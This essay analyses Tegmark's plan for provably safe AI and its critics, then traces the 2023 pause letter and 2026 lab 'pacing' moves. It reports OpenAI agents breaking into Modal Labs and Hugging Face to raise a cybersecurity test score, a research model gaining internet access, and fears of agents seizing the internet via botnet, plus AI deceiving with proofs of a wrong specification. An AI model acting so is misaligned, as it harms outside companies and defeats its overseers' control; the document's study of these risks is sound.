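Tegmark thought people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without trusting it. His plan was to let a neural network learn a task, extract what it had learned into ordinary code, and run that code only after a small program had verified a proof that the code was safe.

The extraction relies on mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internal numbers to work out how it computes its answers. Tegmark calls this artificial neuroscience, with the advantage that researchers can read every neuron at any moment without measurement error. They had already found that language models store facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, in large grids of numbers, which is less efficient than using a database.

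He later showed that the whole process works on a very small problem. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then studied the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified programming, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network had never seen. No amount of testing could establish that. Addition is about the easiest case, though, since people already knew the algorithm and could say exactly what a right answer was.

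The final step depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark suggested reversing the approach of antivirus software, which blocks programs known to be harmful and lets everything else run. A computer would instead run a program only if it came with a proof that it was trustworthy. The code and the proof could be far too long for anyone to read, because a person would only need to trust the proof checker.

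Five months after the podcast, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the full plan in *Provably safe systems*. AI may write the code and the proof, but people keep control of the specification, the exact statement of what the code must do, and AI may not write the proof checker. One existing checker is 300 lines of Python. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof, starting with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories and later extending to the chips that run AI. Tegmark and Omohundro compared the rules to drug approval, where a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. These rules, like the guard rails Tegmark proposed to Fridman, would have to bind every company, because verification costs money and a lab that skipped it would get ahead of one that didn't.

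### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected that a superintelligent AI could deceive people with such a proof. Tegmark answered that code checks the proof, so the AI has nobody to persuade. He did not believe that even a superintelligence could prove that there are only finitely many primes, since that is false.

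Tegmark is right about this, as long as the checker has no bugs and the AI cannot tamper with the machine running it. But an AI could still deceive people with a valid proof of the wrong property. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of how well AI writes verified code, includes linear search, which looks through a list for an item. If a specification required only that the item be at any position the program reports, a program that always answers "not found" would meet it, and a proof checker would accept the proof. An expert would quickly spot this gap, but a specification of "safe for humanity" would have gaps that no expert had thought of.

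Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. This is sensible, and verified security would also make it harder for an AI to escape or for someone to steal it, but it postpones the problem of specifying the harder requirement.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. Kurt Gödel showed that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a clever enough AI may find. The inference is sound for a precisely described machine with finitely many states. But a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ states, so a proof may exist but be far too long to find. Requiring one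 would therefore rule out many safe systems. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept that, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

### The physical world

The most damaging criticism is that proofs are about symbols, not physical systems. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions.

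Proving safety is much harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI designing biological molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dickson points out that predicting a new virus's effects exactly would mean simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells, perhaps for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

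A commenter under Dickson's post replied that he was attacking an exaggerated version of the idea. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens would not require a simulated body. This proposal is reasonable and useful against terrorists copying smallpox, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligence, which could design something not on any list. The exaggeration was also partly in the original, since "provably safe for humans" is a much broader promise than blocking known pathogens.

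Even with a perfect model of a machine, someone would still have to check that the actual machine matches it. Dickson argues that buyers would need continuous physical inspections to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised the broader doubt that a proof based on today's physics might stop being relevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry compared with the gaps in biology.

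Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes two other objections. First, he says even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many to verify. This doesn't apply to Tegmark's plan, which replaces the neural network with code for that reason. Second, he says ordinary code will not match neural networks at what they do best, so companies will keep using the networks. He adds that a safe tool does not stay a tool for long, because someone will ask it for the best action and put it in a loop. Tegmark had made the same point to Fridman about GPT-4, and it counts against his own plan unless the hardware also restricts what the loop can do.

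### Progress on proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since become much better at both. Tegmark calls the combination "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, where a person describes a program in plain English and hopes for the best. He was one of the researchers behind a set of 12,504 specifications that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used to test language models:

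| Language | Share of specifications for which AI wrote verified code |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny is easiest partly because an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to guide the proof step by step. On the simpler task of verifying existing Dafny code, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results come from 2025 models, and AI has become far better at proofs since.

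Researchers have also moved on to larger programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which AI has to complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025), Tegmark said his team was verifying the messaging app Signal.

This answers a doubt about the plan that was reasonable in 2023, but it does little to help with writing the specification, which people supplied in all these tests. It is clear what a correct sorting program must do, but nobody has written an equivalent specification for an AI that runs a company or advises a government.

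Extraction is the other open problem. Tegmark conjectured in the 2025 talk that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and on his view a near-superintelligence could write down much more. If he is right, the plan works best with the systems that are most dangerous to run. Tegmark and Omohundro warned in 2023 that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be an AGI already, which could be too late. They hoped that a separate AI could do the extraction by studying the network from outside.

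### Six months or thirty years

All this was going to take much longer than six months, as Yudkowsky said at the time. In a March 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he explained that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that AI had taken more than 60 years to get this far, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first attempt, since a failure might leave nobody to try again.

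Progress on Tegmark's proof plan supports Yudkowsky's view that a six-month pause was too short. More than two years after the podcast, the plan's best results were still for programs with clear specifications. Six months could have been enough for the labs to agree on some common rules, but that is a separate and much easier job.

Tegmark told Fridman that he shared Yudkowsky's view that there was a large chance humanity would not survive, and that this made him sad, especially because he had a young child. But he did not think the situation was hopeless, because more people were taking the danger seriously and he thought extracting knowledge into verifiable code offered a technical way forward. He compared giving up to waging psychological warfare on yourself, because people who are sure they will fail stop trying. That is a good reason to keep working, though it doesn't show how likely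 the work is to succeed. He also wanted to hear more about what people stood to gain, including life spreading into space and flourishing for billions of years, because he thought they would fight harder for a future they wanted.

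## How the call was received and whether anyone paused

The letter made headlines around the world, and most critics responded to it rather than the podcast. Apart from Carrigan's complaint about Moloch, reactions to the episode seem to have come mostly from listeners discussing it online. One listener who wrote a summary found the idea of checking AI systems with proofs too vague to be useful. The criticism was fair at the time, because Tegmark and Omohundro had not yet published the full plan. A reader of the summary liked "suicide race" as an answer to people who say the United States must stay ahead of China. Another doubted that anyone could impose a very long pause before AI had shown in practice what harm it could do, as the Trinity test did for nuclear weapons.

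### Objections to the letter

Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models replied within days. They wanted people to focus on what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and filling the internet with synthetic media. In their view, FLI was distracting people from this with a science-fiction scenario and making AI sound more capable than it was.

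FLI answered in its FAQ that it was also deeply concerned about present harms, including discrimination and misinformation. Its demands partly support this. Auditing and legal liability would help against harms that existed in 2023, and Gebru and her co-authors agreed with the letter about watermarks. But the pause would have done nothing about GPT-4 or any other product already on sale, so their criticism of the letter's main demand was right. Their claim that FLI was exaggerating what AI could do looks much weaker now, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

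LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as virtue signalling that had no effect. He had an interest in the matter because he had also co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up training its own large models. But it is reasonable to ask whether the signatories expected it to achieve anything.

### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) questioned early signatories of the letter for *Why They're Worried*, a study for an MIT course. They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly everyone with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. FLI had personally invited many of the early signatories, so they may not be typical of the 30,000 or so who followed, and the study leaves out everyone who refused to sign.

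Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Several of these are close to what Gebru and her co-authors wanted people to discuss. Since some people signed because of present harms, the letter did not simply pull attention away from them.

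The letter's signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, doubted that they would pause, partly because none of them trusted the others to do the same. Tegmark makes the same argument under the name Moloch. Struckman and Kupiec, who cite his conversation with Fridman, noticed that he was the only signatory to use that name.

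Hoffman was partly right, because signing a request that you don't expect anyone to grant is a gesture. But "virtue signalling" suggests that people signed only to look good, whereas those in the study hoped that signing would change what others did.

### The six months after the letter

No lab announced a pause. Altman had already said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May he told a US Senate subcommittee that it had no plans to start within six months. If so, OpenAI could have promised a six-month pause on GPT-5 with almost no change to its plans, and the promise might still have made its rivals more willing to pause.

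Google, which had more to lose from a pause, announced on 10 May 2023 that it was training a model called Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. Gemini is therefore the clearest case of a training run that the proposed pause would have stopped. Musk also incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the letter.

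When the six months were up, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. The signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec much the same in the spring, so this probably wasn't just an excuse for the pause not happening.

Tegmark was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting this conversation, and pointed to hearings in the Senate. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. ChatGPT had become enormously popular a few months earlier, and senators would probably have held hearings on it anyway.

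By then he had also reversed the order of his plan. Under the letter's proposal, labs would pause first to give experts time to write the rules. He now wanted the rules first, from a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and expected some work to pause while companies tried to meet them. This order is more practical because a regulator can hold back one unsafe model without getting every lab to stop at once. It still needs politicians to act in time, which was the problem the pause was supposed to solve.

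In March 2024, a year after publishing the letter, FLI noted that AI companies had made vast investments in infrastructure for training ever larger systems instead of pausing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than another six-month pause. The prohibition was to last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated this demand in a longer list about keeping people in charge of AI.

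Unlike the letter, the new demand was clear about when it would end, because the prohibition continues until its conditions are met. It also allowed labs to train models more powerful than GPT-4, which they had been doing for some time. But it is harder to enforce. An inspector can at least measure the computing power used in a training run, whereas a lab might not know that it is building a superintelligence until it has built one.

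### "Pacing" in 2026

In 2026 the labs themselves began to talk about slowing down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile arms-control agreements. The leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. These conditions are close to FLI's from 2023, but Anthropic gave few details. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down and said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

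Then a group of OpenAI's agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

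On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. By contrast, FLI's best-known signatories in 2023 had mostly been outside the leading labs. The employees' request was also much weaker than FLI's. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, but did not want anyone to slow down yet.

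The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. A pause is an extreme form of pacing under this definition, and a delay of one day would also count.

Critics of the July letter repeated several complaints from 2023. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists among them virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the suspicion that the labs wanted rules that suited them. Another was that the industry could stop the work itself instead of asking Washington to do so. This objection has more force against a chief executive like Amodei than it had against the academics of 2023, but it leaves out the pressure from rivals.

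### Amodei changes his mind about speed

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
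- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His second reason lends some support to the commenter who expected people to wait for a demonstration of harm.

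The 2023 letter was not one of Amodei's reasons. He linked to it, but wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a good argument against a pause for alignment research in 2023. It is a weaker argument against the letter, because FLI also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, none of which requires a dangerous model to study. Several of Amodei's own proposals in 2026 are for institutions of this kind. Work on them could have started three years earlier, though six months without new models might not have made politicians do it.

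Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown even though his chief scientist had signed the July letter. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

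### What the labs actually stopped

The labs stopped some work in 2026. On 18 August, after an earlier pause that Altman blamed on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier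 Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to working on safety.

Shareholders did not prevent Anthropic from delaying training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had made its stock market debut only eleven days before it announced the delay, after raising $81 billion. Tegmark's argument about commercial pressure implies that a long delay would cause a company trouble, but six weeks is too short to test that.

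None of the events of 2026 comes close to meeting all of FLI's terms from 2023, including the minimum of six months:

| | Public | Verifiable | All key actors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter, July** | Yes | Asks for the tools | Signatories from several labs | No pause |
| **Amodei's plan, September** | Yes | Yes, if evaluators get full access | Only if rivals and governments join | No set period |
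| **OpenAI's pause, September** | Yes | Known from OpenAI's own account | OpenAI only | 11 days |
| **Anthropic's delay, November** | Yes, once under way | Partly, as evaluators have started work | Anthropic only | At least six weeks |

The labs have made the most progress on verification. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop could see whether a lab had started a training run. Outside observers still wanted more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

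### How much time a delay buys

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model behind this estimate was slightly too pessimistic. But the setback is still much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the run can use whatever its staff learn in the meantime.

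This is awkward for the 2023 letter too, since FLI also wanted to stop the largest training runs while other research went on. At the same ratio, a six-month pause would have delayed progress by only about nine to thirteen days. The delay would surely have been longer in 2023, when progress depended more on building bigger models and AI did little of the research. Still, a ban on large runs is an incomplete way to slow AI, because progress can continue through other research.

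Under Amodei's other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. He suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. In their post *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each wait would delay superintelligence (ASI). They estimated a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

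Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of one year. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by arguing that moving researchers to safety work was also costly. This is a fair point, because how people use the time matters as much as how much of it they get, but it doesn't make up for a wait so much shorter than the one Amodei described.

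Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter in 2023, was less patient. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

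### Whether a pause is still "infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei still did not support Tegmark's proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that it is possible to build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In an earlier interview, he had said that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him for proposing even slight measures, which closely resembles the pressure Tegmark calls Moloch.

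Lifland disagreed with him about the risk and the remedy. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. This answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states better than a simple call to stop would, because it includes a fallback if China refuses. The risk is that the United States would lose some of its lead before learning whether China would agree.

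Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland expects getting the risk very low to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

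Amodei faces this problem too. By his own estimate, the lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra year or two he hopes for would use it all up unless China also slowed down or chip export controls lengthened the lead.
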